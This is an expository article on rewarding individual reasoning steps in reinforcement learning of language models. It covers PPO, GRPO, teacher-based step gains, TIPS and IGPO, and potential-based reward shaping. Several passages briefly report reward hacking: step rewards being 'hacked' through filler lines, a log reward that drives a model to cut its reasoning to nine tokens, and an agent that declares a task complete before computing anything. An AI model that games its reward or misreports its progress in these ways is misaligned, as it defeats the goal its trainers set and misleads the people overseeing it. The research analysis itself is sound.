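# Rewarding reasoning steps by how much they raise a teacher model's chance of the correct answer

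## Why reasoning models are given rewards before the final answer

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward behavior more likely. This has become a standard way to teach large language models to reason, which means working through a problem in writing before giving an answer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, credits systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with showing that a reward for the correct final answer can by itself lead a model to produce long chains of reasoning. Such training usually gives a single reward at the end. A newer group of methods also rewards each reasoning step, to make up for what the final reward leaves out.

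### A solution as a sequence of decisions

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from agents that act in a changing environment, but it also fits text fairly well. In the mapping given in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026), the language model in training is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action in a given state. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Adding that token to the text produces the new state.

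In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) count a whole line of reasoning as one action. This coarser unit is called a step. For a model that searches the web or runs code, a step is a full turn, made up of some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. A rollout is a solution sampled from the model, or the rest of a solution sampled from some point onwards.

The outcome reward is the reward for a correct final answer. For a question $x$ and a solution $y$ of $H$ tokens, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write it as

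$$r(s_t, a_t) = 0 \ \text{ for } t < H, \qquad r(s_H, a_H) = R(x, y).$$

In mathematics, $R$ is typically 1 if the answer matches the reference answer, the known correct one, and 0 otherwise. All the rewards before the last are zero, so the total is $R$, and a policy that maximises its expected reward also maximises its chance of a correct answer. Much of the appeal is that the reward matches the goal exactly. Checking the answer also takes little computation, since a short program can do it. However, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that outcome rewards do not show which reasoning step caused success or failure.

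### Ten steps and one mistake

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and step six drops a minus sign. The other nine steps are sound, given what precedes them, but the final answer is wrong and the reward is 0. Training that relies on this reward alone applies the same rule to all ten steps and makes them all less likely. If two errors cancel out and the answer is right, training reinforces both errors. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

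Training on outcomes still works because most of the undeserved blame averages out over many samples. A sound opening line appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and a dropped sign appears more often in wrong ones. The number of samples needed grows with the length of the solution. Zhang puts a solution to a grade-school problem at roughly 500 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at about 23,000 on average. Agents that use tools write far more; in one software-engineering set-up they averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Zhang considers equal credit for every token crude but workable for a single written solution. It is much less informative for agents, since a wrong tool call at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

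### Value, advantage and the critic

Reinforcement learning has had a precise way of talking about deserved credit since long before language models. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the total reward the policy can expect if it carries on from there. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and later rewards count as much as early ones, the value is simply the policy's chance of finishing correctly. The action value $Q(s, a)$ is the same expectation after the policy has taken action $a$. The advantage is the difference between them:

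$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

An action's advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average from the same point. In written reasoning, each step leads to exactly one next state, so a step's advantage is the value after the step minus the value before it.

Suppose the policy would reach the correct answer in 60% of attempts continued from step five of the faulty solution, but in only 10% of those continued from step six, where the sign is dropped. In that 10%, it later corrects the error. The advantage of step six is then −0.5. If step seven carries the wrong expression forward and the chance stays at 10%, its advantage is zero, so step six is penalized for the error and step seven is not.

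These chances are unknown. One remedy is to train a critic, a second network that learns to estimate the expected future reward from any state. Subtracting even a rough estimate from the actual reward removes part of the noise in training, because the policy is then updated based on how much better or worse the result was than expected, rather than on the raw score.

### How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

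In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a batch of solutions, the scoring rule rewards them, and a critic estimates the value at each token. In the basic form that Xiao and Zhu derive, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the estimated value after it, minus the estimated value before it. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. To keep each update small, PPO caps the benefit from moving the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1. In language-model training, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

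In principle, then, PPO already assigns credit token by token, but how well it does so depends on the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the main alternative to PPO, notes that the critic is typically a model about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper adds that when only the last token receives a reward, it may be hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

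The alternative is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares solutions with one another. The policy writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), each solution $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the group supplies the yardstick:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token of solution $i$ gets this same number as its advantage. With eight solutions of which two are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token of a correct solution gets about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets about −0.58. The ten-step solution with one dropped sign therefore gets about −0.58 on every token. GRPO doesn't need a critic, but it also doesn't distinguish between good and bad steps within a solution.

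Comparing solutions within a group is useful only if their rewards differ. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group's rewards. The same happens if all eight are correct. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, found that the number of all-correct groups keeps rising during training. It therefore keeps sampling, and discards groups that are entirely right or entirely wrong, until the batch is full of mixed ones. This restores the signal, but the discarded solutions still take compute to generate. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applied this filter while training a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, and the filter removed 60.7% of the groups in one run. That share will vary with how hard the questions are for the model. The filter also removes the questions that the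 policy always fails, which are the ones it has most to learn from. Eight failed attempts at such a question need not be equally bad, since one may go wrong in the first line and another only in the last. An outcome reward scores both as 0, whereas a dense reward, which is given at many points along the solution, could separate them.

### Earlier sources of step-level feedback

Researchers first relied on people for feedback on reasoning steps, before looking for a cheaper signal. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. The two kinds of feedback led to similar error rates on final answers. Without a reward model to help choose among solutions, the error rate was 23.5% for a model trained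 on final answers and 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The difference was larger in the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step for the best model that learned directly from final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step-level feedback. The size of this gap is uncertain because human raters disagreed substantially about individual steps (the range around the 12.4% figure is 2.1% to 22.8%).

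In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) took human labelling much further. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH dataset, as positive, neutral or negative. Correct and reasonable steps were positive if they advanced the solution and neutral if they did not. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On recent mathematics and science exam questions, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, the model reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The researchers attribute the difference to easier credit assignment, because a step label shows where a solution first went wrong. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the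 model that wrote the solutions, so the study left open whether step rewards make a better policy.

Labels on this scale are expensive, and *DeepSeekMath* estimates that about 20% of those in the OpenAI dataset are wrong. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with sampling. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had another language model, the "completer", finish it eight times. Under their soft rule, the label is the fraction of completions that reach the reference answer. Under their hard rule, it is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise. In a check on 160 steps that they labelled by hand, the hard rule was right for 86% with four completions per step. It became less accurate with more completions, since a bad step is labelled 1 if even one completion reaches the answer by luck. They trained a reward model on the hard labels, used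 its scores as step rewards in PPO, and compared the result with PPO on an outcome reward.

| Policy | Test | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 70.8% | 73.2% | 2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MATH | 20.8% | 21.6% | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 81.8% | 84.1% | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 31.3% | 33.0% | 1.7 |

All four gains are small. Both kinds of reward came from learned models rather than a direct check of the answer, so the table compares two reward models of similar origin. *DeepSeekMath* also tested step rewards within GRPO, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. It normalised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. This version also outperformed the one that used only outcome rewards. Citing that work in 2024, Setlur and colleagues put the benefit of automatic step rewards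 over outcome rewards at 1 to 2 percentage points, and wrote that this raised serious doubts about their usefulness. The doubts were reasonable, because labelling each step required running a completer eight times.

Setlur and colleagues blame much of this on what the step scores measured. A Math-Shepherd label measures how promising a solution is after a step, which may have little to do with the step itself. If one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, and another raises it from 20% to 40% in a weaker solution, the harmful step gets the higher score. Labels for correctness have a different flaw, because a line that restates the question is correct but makes no progress. Rewarding every such line encourages the policy to write more of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* refers to this kind of exploitation when it describes badly designed step rewards as easier to "hack" than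 outcome rewards. An extra reward can therefore steer training away from correct answers, and the theory of potential-based shaping gives conditions under which it does not.

Setlur and colleagues propose scoring a step by how much it changes a teacher model's chance of reaching the correct answer, regardless of whether the step looks correct.

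## How a teacher's estimate of success becomes a reward for each step

This proposal requires a number for the teacher's chance of success at every point where one step ends and the next begins. That number is the potential, $\Phi(s)$, of the partial solution $s$. If $s_0$ is the question alone and $s_k$ is the question plus the first $k$ steps, the step gain is

$$g_k = \Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

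This gain has the same form as the advantage of a reasoning step, but uses the teacher's chance of success instead of the policy's. The gain is positive for a step that helps the teacher, negative for a mistake, and near zero for a line that restates the question. The training algorithm multiplies the gains by the shaping weight α and adds them to the outcome reward.

The methods differ mainly in how they measure the potential. Some have the teacher finish the partial solution many times and count the successes. Others append the reference answer to the partial solution and compute the probability the teacher assigns to that answer.

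### Counting successful completions

Setlur and colleagues define the potential of a partial solution as the teacher's success rate when it continues from there. The direct way to estimate this rate is to sample $n$ completions and take the fraction that reach the correct answer, as Math-Shepherd does for its soft labels. A step's gain is the fraction after the step minus the fraction before it. Any teacher model can write the completions.

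Subtracting one estimate from another increases the noise. If the true success rate is $p$, the estimate from $n$ completions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.18 for eight completions at $p = 0.5$. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so a step that truly raises the chance from 50% to 60% would appear harmful in about a quarter of measurements. Cutting the error of the difference to 0.05 takes about 200 completions at each point, for every step of every solution in the batch. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to sampling, and it is the main reason most later methods avoid sampling.

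Setlur and colleagues do the sampling in advance and train a model on the results. They draw a set of "seed" solutions from the teacher, cut each one at every step, and sample further completions from each cut. They then fine-tune a language model, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict the success rate from the partial solution alone. During reinforcement learning, the verifier scores each step without new completions. Its predictions also smooth out some of the sampling noise because it learns from many similar partial solutions.

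The sampling budget can go towards more seed solutions, which cover more kinds of step, or more completions per cut, which make each label more accurate. Setlur and colleagues found that more seed solutions worked better when the budget was small, and more completions per cut when it was large. They also used part of the budget to look for places where a promising solution goes wrong, which they identified by a step with a low success rate following a partial solution with a high one.

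Once trained on its labels, a verifier can score steps on new questions without a reference answer. Setlur and colleagues also used theirs to guide a search for solutions at test time. The verifier's predictions contain some error, which may grow as the policy starts to write text unlike the seed solutions.

### Reading off the probability of the reference answer

The training system can append the reference answer to a partial solution and run the teacher over the text once to get a probability for each token of the answer. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the teacher would answer in exactly those words. This requires no sampling, so the same text and teacher always produce the same number.

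*PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), short for "progressively ascending confidence reward", applies this to mathematics. It starts a new step at each line break or at a full stop followed by a space, and merges any fragment shorter than five tokens into the step before it. After each step, it appends the lead-in "So the final answer is" and the opening of the box that normally holds the answer, then scores the reference answer. The lead-in matters because a bare number after half a derivation is improbable text even when it is the correct answer. Wang and colleagues' IGPO does the same for search agents, with a short closing thought and the tags that mark a final answer as its lead-in.

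The result is the teacher's chance of being right if it had to answer immediately, whereas a success rate over completions measures how often it is right when it can continue reasoning first. If the second line of a solution picks the right substitution and ten lines of routine algebra remain, the teacher may succeed in nearly all its completions yet still be unable to state the answer at once, so the immediate probability hardly changes. The gap should be smaller for factual questions, because a search result that contains the answer raises both probabilities.

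The likelihood method also depends on how the answer is worded. A program that checks answers can accept both 1/2 and 0.5, but the probability of one string doesn't include the probability of the other. The method also requires a reference answer to score. Wang and colleagues call this requirement the main limitation of IGPO. Sampling completions requires only a test that a finished solution can pass or fail, so in principle it also works for tasks such as programming, where many different texts are correct.

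| | Sampled completions | Trained verifier | Probability of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Success after further reasoning | A prediction of the same success rate | Success if the teacher answers at once |
| Cost during training | Many completions per step | One verifier score per step, after sampling in advance | One pass over the answer per step |
| Main source of error | Sampling noise | Prediction error | Exact wording; later reasoning doesn't count |
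| What it needs | A way to check finished solutions | The same, but only while collecting labels | The text of the answer |

### TIPS step by step

*TIPS* (turn-level information-potential reward shaping; Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete recipe for a likelihood-based reward. It trains models to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Each turn contains one search, which returns three passages, and the model can search up to four times per question.

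The algorithm first cuts the dialogue into turns. $S_0$ is the question, and $S_k$ is everything up to and including the passages from turn $k$. At each cut, the teacher scores every accepted answer $A^{(1)}, \dots, A^{(M)}$, and the potential is the log of their summed probability:

$$\Phi(S) = \log \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{\text{teacher}}(A^{(m)} \mid S).$$

The probabilities add because the accepted answers are alternatives. If both "New York City" and "NYC" are correct, the teacher's chance of a correct answer is the chance of writing one or the other. The teacher here is a frozen recent copy of the policy. The reward for turn $k$ is the scaled difference

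$$\Delta_k = \alpha\,[\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})].$$

TIPS places this reward at the end of the turn and gives every other token in the turn zero. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it, so the reasoning and the query in turn $k$ receive credit for $\Delta_k$, the rewards of later turns and the outcome reward. The passages affect the teacher's probabilities, but the update skips their tokens because the policy didn't write them.

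To set α, Xie and colleagues run a short pilot, measure the typical size of the differences, and choose the value that makes turn rewards average about 0.2 in absolute value. A correct final answer gets a reward of 1, so the outcome reward stays dominant.

The main text adds the probabilities of the accepted answers and takes the log of the sum, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix takes the log of each probability and averages the logs. The two formulas can give rewards of opposite sign. Suppose a search raises the probability of "New York City" from 0.30 to 0.60 and lowers that of "NYC" from 0.01 to 0.001. The summed probability rises from 0.31 to 0.601, which gives a reward of +0.66. The average of the logs falls from −2.90 to −3.71, which gives a reward of −0.80, because the unlikely abbreviation counts as much as the likely answer. The cost analysis in the same appendix assumes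 an average of two accepted answers per question, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the formulas, and only the one in the main text measures the chance of a correct answer.

TIPS adds little computation because each context $S_k$ begins with the whole of $S_{k-1}$, so the teacher can store its intermediate results and process the dialogue only once. In Xie and colleagues' estimate, a dialogue grows to about 3,700 tokens and the teacher scores two ten-token answers at five points, for a total of 100 answer tokens. Most of the teacher's computation therefore goes to processing the dialogue. Teacher scoring adds about 12% to the computation of a PPO training step for all five models they tested.

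The measured increase in time is somewhat larger. Scoring raised the time per training step from 30.6 to 36.0 seconds (18%) for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 93.0 to 108.2 seconds (16%) for one with 7 billion. These figures come from timing a TIPS run with and without scoring. A comparison with separate PPO runs would mostly reflect differences in response length. The smaller model, for instance, averaged 552 tokens per response under TIPS and 1,367 under PPO, and its training steps took about half as long under TIPS.

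### IGPO and the choice between probability and log-probability

IGPO also rewards each search turn by the change in the answer's probability, but without the log. Let $p_{t,j}$ be the probability that the teacher gives to token $j$ of an $L$-token reference answer, after reading the question, the rollout up to turn $t$ and the answer's earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues' reward for turn $t$ is then $r_t$, where

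$$P_t = \big(p_{t,1}\; p_{t,2} \cdots p_{t,L}\big)^{1/L}, \qquad r_t = P_t - P_{t-1}.$$

The teacher is the current policy $\pi_\theta$, and the algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number so that training can't raise it by changing the scoring model directly. $P_t$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, $P_t$ is 0.36, while the probability of the whole answer is 0.045. Averaging keeps the score from shrinking toward zero for long answers, but $P_t$ is the chance of a correct answer only when the answer is a single token.

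The final turn instead gets the outcome reward, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. Because the turn rewards usually differ between rollouts, the policy can still learn from a group of solutions that are all wrong, which isn't possible with plain GRPO.

A worked example shows how the two formulas differ. The question has one accepted answer, which is a single token, so both methods use the same probability. The teacher gives this answer a probability of 0.10 from the question alone, then 0.40, 0.20 and 0.80 after the first, second and third turns.

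| Turn | Before | After | Plain difference (IGPO) | Log difference | TIPS reward with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 | +1.39 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +0.60 | +1.39 | +0.28 |

The plain difference rewards turn 3 twice as much as turn 1, while the log difference rewards them equally because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and each turn multiplies the probability by four. The difference between the two methods matters most when the teacher starts with almost no chance of the correct answer. A first search that raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the answer a hundred times more likely, but its plain gain is only 0.0099. Its log gain is 4.61, or 0.92 after scaling, which is nearly as much as the reward for a correct final answer.

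For the same reason, the log can give large rewards for changes of no practical importance. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand earns the same 0.92, even though the teacher would still almost never answer correctly. A plain probability can't reward such changes so heavily, since no gain can exceed 1.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared the two as rewards for complete chains of reasoning. They point out that the plain probability of the reference answer equals the expected value of a 0-or-1 reward for matching it. Training on either reward therefore has the same goal, and with either one the policy learns almost nothing when the chance of success is close to zero.

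Their results support both points. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters always wrote its most probable token, it scored 43.3% on the MATH dataset after training with the log reward, 44.2% with the plain one and 42.7% with ordinary 0-or-1 rewards. When it sampled its answers, its score fell to 34.7% with the log reward and about 41.4% with the other two. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that the log reward leads a model to spread its probability over all plausible answers, because it penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

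On long mathematical proofs, the plain reward barely improved the same model, raising the average log-probability per token of the reference proofs from −1.287 to −1.286. The log reward raised it to −1.112, but the model achieved this by cutting its reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, and it ended up no better than a model trained to write the proof with no reasoning. These runs had no separate outcome reward and no step rewards, so they are indirect evidence about TIPS and IGPO. They suggest that the log is useful for getting a signal from hard questions but risky as the main objective, which fits Xie and colleagues' choice of a small α.

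Whichever scale a method uses, gains from different turns may not be comparable. IGPO rescales all the rewards from a group of rollouts together. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) object in *A²TGPO* that an early search starts from little evidence, while a later one builds on what earlier searches found. If the second search returns most of what the agent needs, even a good third search has little left to add. They found that contexts from different rollouts for the same question had an average similarity of 0.62 at the same turn number and 0.38 at different ones. Their method therefore compares each gain only with gains at the same turn.

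### What Bayes' rule says about the log gain

The log has another property, which connects the reward to a different family of training methods. Let $Y$ be the reference answer, $h_k$ the step in question and $H_{<k}$ the steps before it. Every probability below also depends on the question $q$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(Y \mid q, H_{<k}, h_k) = \frac{p(h_k \mid q, Y, H_{<k})\; p(Y \mid q, H_{<k})}{p(h_k \mid q, H_{<k})}.$$

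Dividing both sides by $p(Y \mid q, H_{<k})$ and taking logs gives the identity that Yoon and colleagues derive:

$$\log p(Y \mid q, H_{\le k}) - \log p(Y \mid q, H_{<k}) = \log p(h_k \mid q, Y, H_{<k}) - \log p(h_k \mid q, H_{<k}).$$

The left side is the log gain. The right side is the teacher's log-probability of the step when it has the answer, minus its log-probability of the step when it doesn't. In the worked example, turn 1 multiplied the probability of the answer by four, so if the teacher would write that step 5% of the time without the answer, it must write it 20% of the time with the answer. A large gain therefore means that the teacher is much more likely to write the step when it already has the answer.

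Yoon and colleagues use the identity to argue that the gain is a sensible reward. If the steps come from the model that has the answer, the average log gain is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. They assume that a capable model with the answer in its prompt will write sound reasoning towards it. That assumption is weaker than it looks, because a model that has the answer is also far more likely to write a step that states the correct answer with no argument, so that step also gets a large gain.

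The identity is exact only if all four probabilities come from one consistent joint distribution over steps and answers. A language model produces them from different prompts. The teacher reads the steps and then a lead-in to the answer for the left side, and the answer and then the steps for the right side. Its training does not force the results to agree. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) proves a version of the identity for single tokens, but also only under a stated assumption.

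In a consistent distribution, the probability of the answer before a step equals its average over all the steps the model might write next, so a model's own reasoning could never raise its chance of the correct answer on average. Models reason because it does raise that chance. The immediate-answer probability breaks the rule because it leaves out the reasoning still to come.

A success rate over completions includes that reasoning, and the identity holds exactly for this rate when "the attempt succeeds" replaces $Y$. If a step raises the teacher's success rate from 10% to 40%, the step is four times as common among the teacher's successful attempts from just before the step as among all its attempts from there.

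### How the reward differs from distillation

A reward from a teacher model can resemble distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes an on-policy form in which the student writes the solutions and the teacher supplies a signal at every token. The student scores well where it writes what the teacher would have written.

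A step gain doesn't depend on how likely the teacher was to write the step. Suppose the policy writes an unusual substitution once in 100 attempts and the teacher writes it once in 10,000. The log ratio of the teacher's probability to the policy's is −4.6, so distillation discourages the step. If the teacher's success rate after reading the substitution rises from 20% to 70%, the step gain is +0.5. The teacher may well write a restatement of the question, but reading one doesn't raise its success rate, so the restatement earns no step gain. This is why Setlur and colleagues separate their method from distillation, which in most cases can't take a student beyond its teacher. Step gains don't have this limit, and even a teacher weaker than the policy can provide useful ones.

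The line becomes less clear in self-distillation, where one model plays both roles. The teacher is the same model as the student but has extra context $c$ in its prompt, such as a verified solution or the reference answer. The signal for a token $y_t$ in a solution to question $x$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

With the reference answer as $c$, this is the right side of Yoon and colleagues' identity for a single token. Summed over the tokens of a step, it equals the step's log gain, provided the model is consistent. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) sums over the whole solution $y$ and gets the total log gain, $\log P(c \mid x, y) - \log P(c \mid x)$. The paper uses this result to place self-distillation within potential-based shaping.

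In practice the two signals differ. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) measured the token signal from a teacher that had only the final answer, and found little structure except a rise near the point where the solution states that answer. This is partly because a short answer contains little information. The paper proves that over a whole solution, the information the answer can supply is at most its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is in advance. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the limit is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, spread over the roughly 23,000 tokens of a DeepSeek-R1 solution to such a problem. Log step gains have a similar limit. Their sum over one solution can't exceed minus the log of the starting probability, which is 2.30 in the worked example.

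A TIPS turn includes the passages that the search engine returns, which can account for most of the rise in the answer's probability, whereas self-distillation scores only the tokens that the model writes. TIPS therefore gives a high step gain to a query that happens to return the right page, even if a model with the answer in its prompt would have been no more likely to write that query.

How training uses the teacher's signal also matters. Standard self-distillation pulls the student's whole distribution over next tokens towards the teacher's. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in agents. In one example, the teacher had an instruction in its prompt that named the right data source, and it solved the task in two turns. The student, trained to match such a teacher, copied the brisk two-turn style without having the instruction.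 It queried the wrong source, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, this training left the agent performing worse than the untrained model.

Su and colleagues also applied the same log ratio to whole turns to measure where the extra context made a difference. In 78% of successful rollouts, exactly one turn accounted for at least a fifth of the total effect. The student could have written most of the other text it imitates anyway, but that turn depends on information the student won't have.

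A step gain carries less of this risk because it only scores text that the policy wrote without the answer, and gives the policy no teacher-written text to copy. Some self-distillation methods have moved in the same direction. For example, *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes RLSD, which uses the outcome reward to determine whether to reinforce or discourage a solution, and the log ratio only to determine how strongly the update acts on each token.

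## What the theory of reward shaping guarantees and which methods it covers

Potential-based shaping adds step rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell published the proof in 1999, and papers on step rewards for language models often cite it as a reason to trust their method. The proof holds only under certain conditions, and most of the step rewards discussed below don't meet at least one of them.

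### The theorem and its proof

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, who use shaping to train simulated robots, write the shaping reward for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the usual choice for reasoning, $F$ is the step gain. By the theorem, adding $F$ to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. This holds for any potential, even a badly wrong one, and for any shaping weight α, because α times a potential is also a potential.

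The proof for γ = 1 takes a few lines. Over a solution of $K$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha\,[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})] = \alpha\,[\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)].$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the terminal potential $\Phi(s_K)$ is zero for every finished solution, a solution with outcome reward $R$ has a total reward of $R - \alpha\Phi(s_0)$. The subtracted term depends only on the question, which the policy doesn't choose, so every policy's expected total shifts by the same amount. A policy that is better than another on the outcome reward therefore stays better by the same margin. With a discount factor below 1, the same cancellation leaves $\gamma^K\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the same argument holds.

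The sum can also start in the middle of a solution. If $G_k$ is the total reward from step $k$ onwards without shaping, the total with shaping is

$$G'_k = G_k - \alpha\,\Phi(s_{k-1}).$$

Step $k$ can't affect the state it starts from, $s_{k-1}$, so shaping shifts the total reward by the same amount for every step the policy might write there. The value and the action value both shift by $\alpha\Phi(s_{k-1})$, so the advantage doesn't change.

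The cancellation prevents a policy from earning extra reward by writing one line that lowers the teacher's probability of the correct answer and another that restores it. The loss on the first line offsets the gain on the second. If only gains counted, the policy would earn more reward each time it repeated these two steps.

The terminal condition, however, can penalize a last step that raises the teacher's probability of the correct answer. In the earlier worked example, that probability went from 0.10 to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.80 over three turns. Suppose the third turn finishes the solution and the potential is the plain probability. The terminal condition replaces the 0.80 with 0, so the third turn's gain becomes −0.20 instead of +0.60, and the three gains add up to −0.10 instead of +0.70. With any shaping that satisfies the theorem, the last step cancels the gains from earlier steps.

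### Terminal states, changing teachers and initial values

Müller and Kudenko credit the terminal condition to a 2017 paper by Grześ: when episodes have a finite length, every terminal state must have a potential of zero. Solutions written by language models always end, so the condition always applies to them. (With γ = 1, any constant shared by all finished solutions would do as well, since it would shift every total equally.)

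Müller and Kudenko meet the condition by defining the potential as 0 in terminal states. In all other states, the potential comes from a learned score. A small vision-language model looks at pairs of images from the robot's task and picks the one closer to the goal, and a second network learns the score from these choices. The score is then mapped to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplied by 0.9 to give the potential. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and the potential drops by at most 0.9, so the final move still earns at least 0.1. A small model makes more labelling mistakes than a large one, but the theorem makes them tolerable, because a poor potential can slow learning without changing the goal. For the same reason, shaping is attractive when the potential comes from an imperfect teacher.

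Some potentials meet the condition without adjustment. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how much text is left to write, on a scale where a long remainder is close to −1 and a finished text is exactly 0. The paper proposes using this estimate as a potential but leaves reinforcement learning with it to future work. By the theorem, this potential couldn't make a model prefer shorter solutions unless the original reward already did.

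Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training. The cancellation only requires that a partial solution has the same potential at the end of one step as at the start of the next. TIPS satisfies this because Xie and colleagues refresh the teacher between batches and never during a rollout. After a refresh, the critic has to learn the new offset, and Xie and colleagues saw small shifts in the returns until it did.

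Wiewiora's result of 2003 helps to explain what shaping does for a learner. It concerns algorithms that store an estimate $Q(s, a)$ for every action and correct it after each step. Take two such learners with identical experience. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some initial estimates. The other receives no shaping, but its initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$. If $Q$ is the second learner's estimate, the first learner's is $Q - \Phi$, and its correction after a step with reward $r$ is proportional to

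$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\,[Q(s', a') - \Phi(s')] - [Q(s, a) - \Phi(s)].$$

The potentials cancel and leave $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$, which is the second learner's correction. The two learners' action values therefore always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$, so both learners rank the available actions in the same order. For such learners, shaping is equivalent to starting with guesses about which states are promising, which experience then corrects. A language model trained with PPO has no table of action values, but its critic plays a similar role.

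### The gap in the TIPS proof

Xie and colleagues use the telescoping argument to prove that TIPS preserves the best policies. They treat each turn as one action, add up the turn rewards, and conclude that shaping changes the return by $-\alpha\Phi(S_{k-1})$. This result requires $\Phi(S_K) = 0$, which they say "can always be enforced by subtracting a constant" from the potential.

Subtracting a constant can't bring the TIPS potential to zero at the end of every dialogue, because the potential is a log-probability that differs from one finished dialogue to another. If the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 at the end of one dialogue and 0.001 at the end of another, the final potentials are −0.11 and −6.91. Subtracting a constant also wouldn't affect training, because the constant cancels in every difference $\Phi(S_k) - \Phi(S_{k-1})$.

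The condition is met only if an explicit rule replaces the last potential with zero, and the published pseudocode has no such rule. The cost estimate counts five scoring points, which fits one after the question and one after each of up to four searches. This suggests that the last score comes after the last search and before the final answer. The team's released code would show whether training included a step that the paper leaves out.

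Without the rule, a dialogue's total reward is

$$R + \alpha\,[\Phi(S_K) - \Phi(S_0)],$$

where $S_K$ is the last context that the teacher scores. The question fixes $\Phi(S_0)$, so training maximizes correctness plus α times the final potential. The policy earns extra for leaving the teacher confident in the correct answer, whether or not the policy gives that answer itself.

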